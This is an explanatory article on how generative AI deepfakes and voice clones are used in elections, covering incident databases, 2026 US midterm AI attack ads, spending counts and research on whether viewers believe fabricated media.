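# How AI is used against candidates and voters, and how election rules respond

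## What counts as political harm from AI, and who records it

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. People have used it in elections to make politicians appear to say things they never said, to invent voters and news broadcasts, and to phone the public in someone else's voice. Most of the debate concerns deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered images, audio clips or videos that show a real person doing or saying something they did not. A voice clone is synthetic speech built from recordings of a real person's voice. People also still use cheapfakes, an older kind of misleading media made by ordinary editing without AI, such as a clip slowed down until the speaker sounds drunk. A chatbot, a program that answers in conversation using a large language model (a system trained on huge amounts of text), can mislead voters without imitating anyone.

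Plenty of AI use in politics harms no one. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) describes two ads from a Republican primary in Kentucky. One, supporting Representative Thomas Massie, featured an AI-generated elephant with Trump-like hair. The other showed deepfakes of Massie dining and checking into a hotel with two Democratic congresswomen. The elephant is obviously not real. The hotel ad shows real people in events that never happened, though a viewer might read it as a crude joke. Most disputes about what counts as harm concern ads like this.

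### How software copies a face or a voice

To make a classic face swap, according to a teaching page from MIT, the maker runs a large set of images of each person's face through software that learns the general layout of a human face and the particular features, tones and textures of the two people. The trained model can then lay one face over the other in an existing video. A related method keeps the original face and changes only its expression, so that a politician's mouth and eyebrows follow an actor's. GAO's *Deepfakes*, a 2020 briefing from the audit office of the US Congress, reported that hundreds or thousands of training images were needed, and gave this as the reason celebrities and government leaders were the most common subjects.

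Newer image generators are mostly trained in advance, and a typed request is often enough to produce a picture of a well-known person. Hany Farid, a computer scientist who specialises in detecting fakes, explains one design in GBH's *How AI Deepfakes Are Really Made*. One program turns random pixels into a picture, and a second compares the result with millions of photographs of real faces. The first program adjusts its output after every rejection until its pictures pass. This training is slow, but making a picture afterwards takes seconds.

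Cloning a voice requires even less. Farid uploaded about three minutes of his own speech to a commercial service, which extracted his intonation, pace and pauses. He could then type any sentence and the clone would speak it. The service asked whether he had permission to use the voice, but anyone could have clicked the button to confirm it. An expert interviewed in Scientific American's *AI Audio Deepfakes Are Quickly Outpacing Detection* said such services cost $5 a month. In another method, called speech-to-speech, someone reads the lines aloud and the software converts the recording into the target's voice. For video, other software redraws the mouth to fit the new audio. Farid has a clip of himself speaking Spanish and Japanese, though he doesn't speak either language.

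Politicians are convenient to copy because their work leaves behind hours of clear public speech and well-lit video, though this matters less now that cloning a voice takes so little audio. In July 2025 Rachel Tobac, who runs a security training firm, told CNN, in a story carried by KTVZ, that a believable clone took less than 15 seconds of speech, where six months earlier she had needed one to two minutes. Half of an ordinary campaign ad would be enough, and so would a school-board member's only appearance on the local news. Politicians still differ from other targets because the audience already knows their voices and would care what they said. In Farid's tests, people correctly told real speech from cloned speech about 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With photographs they did no better than guessing.

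### The people harmed, and the kinds of harm

Candidates are the obvious targets. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) describes an ad from the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's Senate campaign arm, in which an AI-generated James Talarico, then the Democratic candidate in Texas, smiles at the camera and recites his old social media posts. The posts were real, as Axios noted, but Talarico never filmed himself reading them.

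Voters and party supporters can be the audience for a fake, its subject, or both. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI harms, has a *Voters* page listing entries that name voters as a harmed party. One entry concerns three apparently AI-generated videos from December 2025 in which supposed expatriates at Pristina Airport say they will not vote for the Kosovo politician Albin Kurti. The microphones in shot imitated those of two real broadcasters. The videos gave viewers a false picture of what their fellow citizens thought by attributing to the diaspora opinions it had not expressed.

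Officials and other prominent figures make up the rest. Wright and Schwartz (2025) report that an impostor used a clone of Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice to contact at least five people, including three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. No election was at stake, but the impostor claimed to speak for a government. Celebrities belong here too, because a forger can imitate a famous voice to endorse or attack a candidate.

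Each kind of harm can occur in more than one of these groups. The most obvious is damage to reputation. In October 2026, two videos on X used a former student's identity to accuse Talarico of sexual assault; the former student said that he was not the person shown and that the accusation was false. Deception can also do harm without damaging anyone's reputation. In late 2025, fourteen TikTok videos imitating Kosovo television news reportedly reached an audience of hundreds of thousands, and they probably distorted viewers' sense of how much support each party had. Some fakes aim to discourage people from voting. In January 2024, a robocall in a fake Joe Biden voice urged New Hampshire Democrats to stay away from their primary. Editors have linked this case to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 674*, a survey entry on that year's elections. Harassment can hurt its target even when every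 viewer knows the material is fake. Reportedly AI-generated videos have shown the former Kosovo president Vjosa Osmani in compromising scenes.

Loss of trust is the hardest harm to attribute to any one event. More than half of Americans told the Pew Research Center in 2025 that they were not confident they could detect AI-generated content, according to CNS Maryland's *Experts warn of future campaigns made fake thanks to AI* (2026). That survey measured people's confidence in their own ability, which may not show how any particular deepfake affected them. Walker, Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research*, cite a more drastic case in Gabon, where the mere accusation that a video was a deepfake helped set off a coup attempt. They explain that such cases are rare in the evidence because people see a lot of material over a long time, including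 replies and corrections, so researchers can seldom trace a change in attitude to a single fake.

### Three databases and their entry rules

Human editors run the AI Incident Database. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires each incident to have a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or a credible near miss, and at least one source that supports the essentials. To judge causation, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. The harm can be modest, but it has to go beyond annoyance. An incident is the editors' own short summary of one event, and the source documents are filed under it as reports. A second newspaper story or a later lawsuit becomes another report under the same incident.

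The database has strict rules for political material. It includes a false AI video of a candidate if the video prompts an official complaint. It generally excludes clearly labelled satire, along with AI memes, attack images and ordinary campaign material that are only misleading or offensive. Atherton and McGregor want a bounded use of the material and a documented bad consequence. Many of the AI attack ads of 2026 would presumably fail that test, so their absence from the database doesn't show how common they were.

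The database records public allegations without judging whether they are true, so its entries often use "allegedly", "reportedly" and "purportedly". Editors use these hedges for claims that rest on a source's word or a pending lawsuit, and drop them once a company admits the event or a court or regulator makes a finding. If a company settles without admitting anything, the hedge stays. The title of the Talarico entry calls the videos "purported" deepfakes because nobody has established how they were made, and says they "allegedly" impersonated the former student. A result from detection software may not be enough to remove "purported". The list of developers, users and harmed parties on each incident page likewise begins with "Alleged". Editors tag harmed parties by class first and add names where the person is central to the event. Some tags include a nationality or a political party, as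 in "Voters in Kosovo".

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, does the same job almost entirely by machine. According to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the process runs like this:

1. A commercial service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day supplies clusters of articles tagged with AI topics.
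2. A small language model throws out clusters that look irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, where harm occurred, hazards, where it plausibly could have, and unrelated events.
3. The models classify each article separately as well, and the most common label decides.
4. Another model reads three articles from different outlets and writes the title, summary, country, type of harm and people affected.
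5. The system compares the new event with existing ones and merges close matches. It goes on adding articles for four days, after which a late story is likely to turn up as a separate event.

The OECD screens about 1,000 AI events each day. It gives the number it records as around 10 in one place and 30 in another. It does not verify the underlying press reports.

The OECD's definition of an incident covers injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. It doesn't list elections, so the model has to fit them under one of these harms. The machine-written reasoning in the OECD's *AI Deepfakes Used to Mislead Voters in 2026 US Midterm Campaigns* is that misleading ads undermine democratic integrity and voter trust, that this harms communities, and that the harm is already happening. The reasoning includes no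 evidence about any voter's trust. An editor at the AI Incident Database would be expected to look for a documented consequence first.

The Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, run by researchers at Purdue University, is much narrower and more closely coded. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how student researchers check five social media platforms every week, using separate Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning accounts to capture what the platforms show each side. They also follow the news and import cases from other collections. An image or video qualifies if a politician posted it, if a political figure appears in it, or if it concerns a politically connected event such as an election or the response to a disaster. The database includes cheapfakes and genuine recordings that somebody has called fake. Two people code every item, and a third settles persistent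 disagreements. The coders record whether the person sharing the item presented it as real, its apparent aim (satire is one option), what harm it depicts and, separately, whether anyone has reported real-world harm.

By October 2025 this work had collected 939 images and 502 videos, of which independent fact-checkers had verified only a modest share. The coders keep mainly to English-language material, much of it American. Partly because people tend to believe what they see, Walker and colleagues left out audio-only fakes at the start, a rule that excludes the New Hampshire robocall.

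### Why a count of entries is not a measure of harm

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a comparative study, draws on 1,200 entries from the AI Incident Database, 1,478 from a similar public repository called AIAAIC, and 7,027 from the OECD monitor. The largest count is nearly six times the smallest. Since all three sources cover roughly the same world, the gap must come largely from differences in how they define and collect incidents.

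All of these collections rely on the press, and many incidents are lost before a journalist writes anything. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) sets out six filters. The harm must be detectable, someone must recognise AI's part in it, a record must survive, the record must reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's scope. The biases at each stage multiply. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that events in a heavily covered English-speaking country have a 90% chance of passing each filter, and events elsewhere 60%. About 53 of every 100 events in the first country would reach the database (0.9⁶), compared with fewer than 5 of every 100 elsewhere (0.6⁶). If both places had the same number of events, a researcher who compared the database totals would wrongly conclude that the first had about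 eleven times as many.

*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) finds that incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of incidents involving children, adds that these databases favour sudden, alarming events over slow harms, and that subtle persuasion is among the things they undercount. This matters for elections because a chatbot that shifted many voters slightly would give reporters no event to write about.

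Entries also differ greatly in size. Incident 674 in the AI Incident Database covers election deepfakes in more than 50 countries but has only one press report attached, while the entry for the New Hampshire robocall has 15 reports. Kosovo, with fewer than two million people, has at least eleven separate entries among those shown on the database's page for voters, probably because someone documented its elections unusually carefully. A simple count of these entries would give Kosovo at least eleven times the weight of all the 2024 elections covered by Incident 674.

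Changes in incident counts over time are also hard to interpret. OECD's *AI incidents analysis and trends* reports that the number of incidents is rising while their share of all AI-related news events holds steady. That pattern could result from more news about AI or from harm growing in step with use, and the ratio can't show which. Atherton and McGregor warn against treating counts as safety rates without a denominator, such as the amount of use or the number of people the incidents came from. How often a candidate is targeted also doesn't show how much damage was done. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) describes Talarico as one of the most deepfaked candidates of 2026. He won his Senate race, but that doesn't show whether he would have won by more without the fakes.

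The change since 2023 is clearer in who makes the fakes and how openly they do it. The cases that drew attention in 2023 and 2024 were mostly isolated and covert. They included audio recordings before Slovakia's election, a video slandering Moldova's president, a fake one of Taiwan's Lai Ching-te endorsing his rivals, and the Biden robocall. Some candidates used deepfakes more openly, in campaign ads for the 2024 US presidential primaries, as Walker and colleagues noted. In 2025 several campaigns in state and city races used AI publicly. Route Fifty's *AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025) describes how a Republican in Virginia debated an AI version of the opponent who had refused to debate him, and how Andrew Cuomo posted and then deleted a deepfake attack ad in the New York mayoral race. By June 2026 Axios was finding AI attack ads "everywhere", from both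 parties and in races for governor as well as Congress. Campaigns went on to spend $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the midterms, according to Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026).

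## Campaign ads that fabricate an opponent's words and actions

The $187 million paid for showing the ads. Making them costs far less than it used to, which probably explains much of their spread in 2026. *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) quotes Adrian Shelley of the consumer group Public Citizen as saying that falsehoods like these once needed "a full movie studio". Shelley added that few candidates would have gone to that trouble for something viewers could still easily recognise as fake. Now even a local party can afford to make such ads. Reuters reported that the Republican committee of Loudoun County, Virginia, released three AI-generated ads in February 2026 attacking Governor Abigail Spanberger, who had taken office the month before.

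### From script to airtime

The finished ads show most of how they were made. The maker usually writes a script around something in the target's record, such as an old post, an interview or a spending report. The software then needs pictures and sound of the target to copy. In a Texas state House primary, Kat Wall's campaign made a fake video presenting her Republican opponent, Angelia Orr, as an ally of Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping. The Texas Tribune noticed that the clothes and setting closely resembled those in an interview Orr had given a Waco newspaper four years earlier, though the teeth were the wrong shape and the lips didn't match the voice.

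Editors can also splice AI-generated shots into real footage. One of the Loudoun County ads cuts between Spanberger's real reply to Trump's State of the Union address and AI footage in which she seems to promise "free stuff for illegals". A viewer who remembers the real speech has some reason to believe the fake footage too.

Some ads carry an AI disclaimer, a notice that the maker used AI, because the sponsor chose to add one or a state requires it. The form and placement of these notices vary a lot. The National Republican Senatorial Committee put "AI-generated" in small type in the bottom right corner of its ad against James Talarico. The narrator of Wall's video said at the end that it was a parody using AI tools. Front Line Action, a super PAC (an independent political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums), put its notice both on screen and in the narration of an ad against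 Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan.

The sponsor then buys time on television or streaming services, pays a social media platform to show the ad, or just posts it. Over several days in June 2026, Citizens for Sanity, a conservative group, released six AI ads mocking Talarico. They received about 1.4 million impressions (appearances on a screen) on Facebook, so presumably fewer people than that saw them. The group said it was spending a six-figure sum to promote one of the ads, according to *The Era of Deepfakes Is Giving Democrats Heartache* (Egan and Stein, 2026).

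Strategists told Reuters that AI video saves time as well as money, though they gave no figures. Greenwood (2026) points out in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* that time matters because the election calendar sets ad-makers' deadlines.

Political consultants now use AI routinely, mostly behind the scenes. AAPC's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026) reports that 57% of the 213 members of the American Association of Political Consultants surveyed in March used AI for work every day, up from 34% a year before. While 38% said it had helped most with drafting proposals and internal documents, fewer than one in five named generating videos, graphics or ad copy. A smaller poll, described in Campaigns & Elections' *A New Survey Reveals How Campaign Pros Are Actually Using AI*, had only 68 respondents, split about evenly between the parties.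 According to Anchor Change, a newsletter that helped run the poll, 87% used AI at least several times a week, also mainly behind the scenes.

### Real words, synthetic speaker

To judge whether one of these ads deceives, it helps to ask whether an ordinary viewer would think the event on screen really happened, and whether that viewer would come away with a false idea of what the target said, did or believes. An ad can mislead in one of these ways but not the other.

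The Republican Senate committee's ad of March 2026 shows a synthetic Talarico reading out his old posts. The posts are genuine, including one that called radicalised white men the country's greatest domestic terrorist threat. The ad misleads mainly by fabricating the event, including his comments on the posts. After a voice whispers "white men", he adds, "So true. So true." This makes him seem to endorse in 2026, with some relish, things he wrote years earlier. He may still hold those views, but the ad is not evidence that he does.

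Joanna Rodriguez, the committee's communications director, said Democrats were "panicking after seeing and hearing James Talarico's own words", but the committee had fabricated the audio. Talarico's spokesman, JT Ennis, said his opponents were making deepfakes to mislead Texans.

Consultants disagree about this practice. The AAPC survey asked about a closely similar case, in which realistic AI audio has a candidate reading a quotation that had appeared only in print. If the ad disclosed the use of AI, 48% thought this ethical and 40% unethical. Without disclosure, 14% thought it ethical and 76% unethical. The committee disclosed its use of AI, but in type that Reuters called easy to miss, so its ad falls somewhere between the two cases.

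### Invented speech

The campaign of Ken Paxton, the Republican nominee for the same Texas seat, went further with an ad that shows Talarico scribbling in a Bible with a crayon while declaring that God was "non-binary" and not a Christian. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) calls the speech a fabricated monologue. *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (Walker, 2026) reports more precisely that the makers combined real remarks by Talarico about biological sex, God and Christianity, changed some of the wording and dropped some of the context.

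This mixture is awkward to rebut. Talarico said his opponents were "lying about a candidate in this race", and that he had tried to ban such videos in the Texas legislature. But to correct the wording he would have to explain what he did say about God and gender, which Paxton's campaign would presumably welcome. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Walker that Paxton might have done better to use only the real quotations. By using AI, he risked attracting some of the public's dislike of it.

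In Pennsylvania, Stacy Garrity, the Republican candidate for governor, ran an ad in which a synthetic Josh Shapiro, the Democratic incumbent, talks about taxes, abortion and data centres. Solender (2026) quotes part of the script in *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true*. The fake Shapiro says the ad "was created with AI, thanks to big, beautiful data centers", and that he fast-tracked data centres in the state right after they gave him $5 million in political contributions. Few attentive viewers should mistake this for a real speech, because the opening line discloses the use of AI and no politician would say these things. But they can't tell from the ad whether the allegation about the money is fair. Shapiro's spokesman didn't resolve that question when he dismissed the ad as "cheap, dishonest AI bullshit".

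An earlier deepfake video from Georgia has no such announcement in its script. It came from the campaign of Representative Mike Collins, who was seeking the Republican nomination to face Senator Jon Ossoff, a Democrat. In the video, Ossoff says he has just voted to keep the government shut down. He adds that people say this would hurt farmers, but he wouldn't know because "I've only seen a farm on Instagram." Close listeners might take the joke as a clue that the video is fake, but others could easily believe that Ossoff had sneered at farmers. Collins's spokesperson defended the video as a new tactic for getting past "lopsided legacy media coverage", but did not claim in that statement that Ossoff had said anything like this.

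### Invented scenes

Some ads rely more on images than on speech. The Senate Leadership Fund, a super PAC aligned with Senate Republicans, ran a series showing Ossoff having beauty treatments. The series drew on press coverage of his campaign's spending on hair and makeup, and the narrator says he "talks pretty" but has "an ugly record". The ads carry no AI disclaimer, and Georgia doesn't require one. A senator in a salon chair is plausible, so a viewer could well think the footage is real, but wrongly believing that somebody filmed him there is a fairly minor mistake. Ossoff objected to the practice itself, which he called a slippery slope toward "the destruction of truth in political debate", and said the ad should come down immediately.

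Front Line Action's ad against El-Sayed could leave a much more damaging impression. It shows him playing a board game with his half-sister and the podcaster Hasan Piker, with cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". A made-up family photograph shows El-Sayed, who is Muslim, and Piker with four women in niqabs, while a voiceover says, "His family values are wrong for Michigan". The group told CNN that the ad was "grounded in El-Sayed's own public statements" and in documented reporting about him and people associated with his campaign. That might justify criticism of his associates, but it can't justify a fake photograph that viewers could take as evidence of how his family lives.

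This ad also has the fullest disclaimer of those described here, both spoken and written. A sponsor can fully disclose its use of AI and still show voters a false picture of someone's family. The group behind the ad spent modestly. eNCA's *AI ad blitz distorts US midterms* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP, cites a federal filing showing just over $92,000 spent on advertising against El-Sayed.

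The hotel ad against Representative Thomas Massie, which people came to call the "throuple" ad, is cruder. It depicts him holding hands with the two congresswomen, Ilhan Omar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. The picture is an accusation about his private life, even if a viewer takes it for a joke about his voting record, and a sponsor who wanted only to criticise his votes could have listed them. Mohapatra (2026), in an opinion piece, traces AI ads in that primary to Kentucky 4th PAC, a super PAC that spent nearly $6.8 million on ads in a few weeks and whose official headquarters is a mailbox at an office supply store. Massie blamed the "billionaire puppet masters" of his challenger, Ed Gallrein. Massie lost, but all sides together spent $33 million on the race, so nobody can isolate the effect of one ad.

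Campaign ads often show the target next to someone the audience dislikes. Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that Republican sponsors used AI to place opponents beside figures such as Hillary Clinton and Ocasio-Cortez. Ad-makers have long done this by pasting photographs together. With AI they can show the two people dancing, dining or embracing, which viewers may take as a sign that they have a relationship.

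Some deepfakes fabricate even less. One of several targeting Zach Dembo, a Democratic House candidate in Kentucky, only shows him staring into the camera. Dembo said he had expected his opponents to lie about his record, but not about his appearance.

### Open fantasy and the satire defence

An ad from Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York, is at the harmless end of the range. An AI-generated Tooth Fairy struggles to find cash for children and complains that she "just can't afford to be the Tooth Fairy in Kathy Hochul's New York". Nobody will think this happened, and the ad doesn't attribute invented words to a real person. It makes an ordinary argument about the cost of living, which voters can accept or reject.

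Blakeman's campaign also ran an ad that opens with on-screen text saying the campaign had asked AI for a truthful Kathy Hochul ad. This one shows the governor herself at an upscale dinner and then outside a police precinct, where a man offers her crack. The state's Democrats asked election officials to investigate one of Blakeman's AI ads, alleging that it lacked the label New York requires on materially deceptive media. Blakeman replied that the ad was satire.

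Satire is a good defense against the charge that viewers will think a scene is real, but a much weaker one against the charge that they will get the target's views wrong. In one of the June ads against Talarico, he wears a dress and sings a version of "My Favorite Things" from *The Sound of Music* that lists "changing the gender of all your offspring" among the things he likes. Most people would see that the staging is absurd, but the lyric also attributes a position to him. Tuquero checked it and found it was wrong, since Talarico had said that month that he opposes gender reassignment surgery for minors. In another ad, he rolls out a welcome mat at the border for a group of tattooed men with guns. Talarico did once say the border should have a giant welcome mat, but the makers left out that he also said it should have a lock on the door.

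Angie Holan, director of the International Fact-Checking Network, told The Texas Tribune that many people mistake parody for real material because they scroll quickly and miss the clues. She added that the people who make fakes are too often happy for viewers to take them literally.

### Attacks within a party, and Democratic uses

Many of the ads before the autumn came from primaries and targeted members of the same party. Paxton's campaign showed Senator John Cornyn dancing with the Democratic congresswoman Jasmine Crockett, with small print at the end calling the AI content satire. Cornyn's campaign responded with an AI-generated Paxton driving a convertible with "Mistress #1" and "Mistress #2", a reference to allegations of infidelity. Cornyn also posted an AI video, with no disclosure, that showed Wesley Hunt, a third Republican in the race, as a show dog. Axios found that Brad Raffensperger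 used AI to show his rivals for the Republican nomination for governor of Georgia firing guns in the air and fighting each other with padded sticks. Massie's supporters also used AI, in an ad that showed Gallrein abandoning Trump in a foxhole.

Democrats have more often used AI to promote themselves or make a joke. Crockett posted a cartoonish video of herself and Trump as babies. She also ran an ad that ends with her in front of a huge crowd, which Google's AI system Gemini identified as Google-made AI imagery. Her campaign talked about the hours of craft that went into the ad and didn't say whether it had used AI. The crowd exaggerates her support but fabricates nothing about an opponent. Harry Dunn, a House candidate in Maryland, included a brief shot of AI-generated men in suits marked "Crypto" and "AIPAC" (a pro-Israel lobbying group) throwing golden basketballs. The closest Democratic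 counterparts to the Republican attack ads are the deepfakes that California Governor Gavin Newsom has often posted to mock Trump. As of March, though, the Democrats' national campaign committees had made nothing like the Talarico ad.

### Answering a fake or ignoring it

A candidate who condemns a fake ad or threatens to sue over it may expose more people to it, but if the candidate says nothing, voters who have seen the ad may believe it. Egan and Stein describe how Talarico's campaign faced this choice over the *Sound of Music* ad.

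Ossoff has tried both staying silent and objecting publicly. His campaign declined to comment to Reuters on Collins's farm video, though days after the video ran, it promised a newspaper that it wouldn't use deepfakes to fabricate an opponent's words. By September, Ossoff was on C-SPAN demanding the removal of the salon ad. A super PAC was running a series of ads by then, so staying silent would have done little to limit the audience.

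Talarico's campaign has mostly attacked the tactic. Asked about the June ads, Ennis said opponents were "distorting James Talarico's likeness with AI", and he didn't go through the claims one by one. This avoids repeating them, but it leaves fact-checkers to supply the missing half of the border quotation. Any response also takes time, and Travis Ridout, a political scientist who co-directs the Wesleyan Media Project, told Rogelberg that candidates may spend more time fighting misinformation and less presenting their platform.

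### How many ads, and whose

The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, published its first count of AI ads in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) and a much larger one in *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). Greenwood and Rogelberg reported the October figures. The project finds these ads by following news stories about them, searching for AI disclaimers, and having its own coders look for deepfakes and other AI visuals. Its spending figures for each ad are estimates from AdImpact, an ad-tracking firm.

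| Count published in 2026 | Ads | Spending | Republican or allied sponsors | Democratic or allied sponsors | With AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 28 | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | 18% | 48% |
| September 4 | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% | 11% | 31% |
| October 15 (ads through October 11) | 220 | over $137 million | 81% | 12% | 27% |

The percentages in the table are shares of ads. The other sponsors were independents, issue groups and groups with no obvious party. The Project found less than $50,000 of spending on AI ads for the whole 2024 cycle.

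Deck reported the latest total, $187 million, on November 12, and said that 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. That share seems inconsistent with October's count, in which 81% of 220 ads were Republican and about 42 were not. For those 42 to make up only 10% of the list, it would have to grow to 420 ads within weeks, with every new ad Republican. The 90% more likely refers to spending, since Republicans already accounted for 88% of it in October.

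All these totals miss some AI use, because no federal rule requires a disclaimer and viewers may not notice when a synthetic handshake replaces stock footage. Michael Franz, another co-director, said the team catches obvious deepfakes, such as one of Barack Obama patting a Republican candidate in Maine on the back, but misses subtler uses. The dollar figures overstate how much was spent on faking opponents. The Project includes ads that sponsors only enhanced with AI, as well as those they generated with it, and counts the spending on the whole ad, so it would count the full spending on an ad with two seconds of AI-generated basketballs.

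The search method also affects the measured disclosure rate. In September, 69% of the ads, accounting for 78% of the spending, had no AI disclaimer. The true share is probably higher, because a search for disclaimers easily finds labelled ads, while an unlabelled ad is listed only if a journalist or coder spots it. The search method may also explain part of the apparent fall in labelling since May. In May, the Project's coders had only just begun work, so the list depended heavily on press reports and on the disclaimers themselves.

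The method could also exaggerate the Republican share to some extent. A deepfake of an opponent attracts reporters and is easy for coders to see, while a softer use such as Crockett's crowd can pass unnoticed. If Democrats favour the softer uses, the Project will miss more of their ads. But the September percentages work out at roughly 131 Republican ads and 18 Democratic ones, so the team would have to have missed more than 110 Democratic ads, and no Republican ones, for the parties to be level. Republicans' larger budgets don't explain the gap either. In Senate races between September 28 and October 11, spending was $267 million on the Republican side and $196 million on the Democratic side, according to Wesleyan Media Project (2026). The Republican lead in deepfake attack ads therefore looks solid, but their lead in overall AI use may be much narrower. In the consultants' survey, 64% of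 Republicans and 49% of Democrats used AI daily.

Party policy and attitudes toward AI explain some of the difference. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reported in April that the Democratic National Committee had barred its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude, though it allowed Gemini for some tasks, and that many Democratic operatives worried about privacy and their jobs. Ridout thinks Republican campaigns also expect a milder reaction from their own voters because Trump and other party leaders have backed the build-out of AI.

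That may be true of AI in general, but it doesn't fit fabricated speech well. In an October survey by the AAPC's foundation, 95% of likely voters said it was unacceptable to make a video of an opponent saying something they never said. Even if Republicans were half the sample and accounted for every voter who didn't object, nine in ten Republicans would still have objected.

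## What fabricated media does to viewers' beliefs and votes

Voters can object to fabricated speech and still believe it. A fake normally changes somebody's vote only if the person sees it, believes it, thinks differently of the candidate as a result, and then votes differently or stays at home. Commentators often conflate these steps, for example by treating a million views as a million people deceived.

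The share of voters whose votes a fake directly changes is the product of the shares who pass each step, from seeing it to voting differently. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that in an electorate of one million, 10% see a fake, 40% of those believe it, 10% of the believers change their opinion of the candidate, and 10% of those change their vote. The fake then changes 400 votes. If better software made it convince everyone who saw it, the total would rise only to 1,000. The final share can't exceed the share who pass any one step, so a fake that reaches 10% of voters can't directly change the votes of more than 10%, however convincing it is.

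Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Walker that seeing a public figure do something bad can leave negative feelings even in people who know the footage is synthetic. If she is right, even a plainly absurd ad could do some damage, and an AI disclaimer wouldn't fully prevent it.

### How many people see the fakes

For *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2026) collected 187,778 image posts from X, Bluesky and Reddit between April 24 and 29, 2025, the days around the federal vote. On X, they searched for election keywords such as the party leaders' names and left out reposts and accounts with fewer than 100 followers.

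They then ran the images through a detector, a neural network they had trained on more than five million real and AI-made pictures. They tested it on 1,057 real and 163 fake images from the same social media data, all checked by hand. It correctly classified 99.2% of the real images and 77.9% of the fakes. In the full collection, it flagged 5.9% of images as fake. Allowing for both kinds of error, the true share would be about 6.6%, if the test images were typical. Livernoche and colleagues call all the flagged images deepfakes, which is a broad use of the word, since many of the non-political ones were only logo edits or overlays.

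On X, these images made up 7.9% of the posts but only 0.5% of the views, which the team counted six months later, so the average flagged post got about one-seventeenth as many views as the average unflagged one. A second AI model sorted the flagged images by their apparent message and classed about half as benign or non-political. Politically harmful ones received 0.1% of all views. Most of the accounts that posted large numbers of AI images had modest followings, which probably explains much of the low reach.

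Realistic pictures that imitated news photographs were less common, but drew more views than most other kinds of political picture. A forger who makes a believable picture may therefore reach more people, as well as deceive more of those who see it.

The Canadian figures cover still images that ordinary accounts posted, and leave out video, Facebook, TikTok and paid advertising. Paid advertising is the most important omission for the United States in 2026, because a super PAC can buy an audience, while an account with 300 followers depends on other people sharing its picture. A lack of viewers probably wasn't the main limit on the effect of the big attack ads. It may well have been the main limit on AI fakes in 2024, since PolitiFact found that AI played no outsized role in that year's election misinformation and that people who wanted to mislead still mainly used staged or misdescribed pictures.

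### Whether viewers believe them

Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger ran two experiments on belief in autumn 2020, with a nationally representative sample of 5,724 Americans. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes both. In the first, people scrolled through an imitation Facebook feed of real stories about the Democratic presidential primary. Some feeds also contained an invented scandal about Senator Elizabeth Warren, presented as a deepfake video, an audio clip, a written story or a skit by an impersonator. Other feeds had an ordinary attack ad or no addition.

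A video of a made-up scandal deceived 42% of the people who saw it. Audio about the same scandal deceived 44% and text 42%, and the differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

In the second experiment, the same people had to pick out the deepfakes in a feed of eight news videos, and their success depended heavily on the clip. Only 21% correctly identified a short fake in which Hillary Clinton makes an unremarkable point about her opponent's tax plan, while 89% identified one in which Donald Trump announces his resignation before the election. Lucas attributes the difference to events becoming less credible as they become more controversial. This makes forgery harder, because the fakes that people accept most easily give them little reason to think worse of anyone. But the fake Jon Ossoff's remark about having seen a farm only on Instagram is ordinary enough to believe and still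 rude enough to hurt him.

In the first experiment, the people who knew the most about politics were no better than others at detecting the fakes. They did best in the second, where participants were explicitly asked to find fakes, but still got only about 60% right. A voter glancing at a phone is presumably in a situation closer to the first experiment.

This was in 2020, and fakes have improved a lot since. The effect of that improvement depends on why video did no better than text. If the medium matters little and people judge a scandal by whether it seems in character for the person accused, better video should change nothing. But if video is naturally more convincing than text and visible flaws in the 2020 fakes cancelled that advantage, a flawless fake should now deceive more people than a written lie.

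Some evidence favours the second reading. In *Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes*, Matthew Groh and colleagues (2024) tested 2,215 people on real and invented political speeches. Participants distinguished real speeches from invented ones more accurately with sound and pictures than from a transcript, so they were relying more on the delivery than the words. They also had more trouble spotting deepfakes when the voice came from up-to-date speech software instead of an actor. People who depend on flaws in the delivery will get worse at spotting deepfakes as those flaws disappear.

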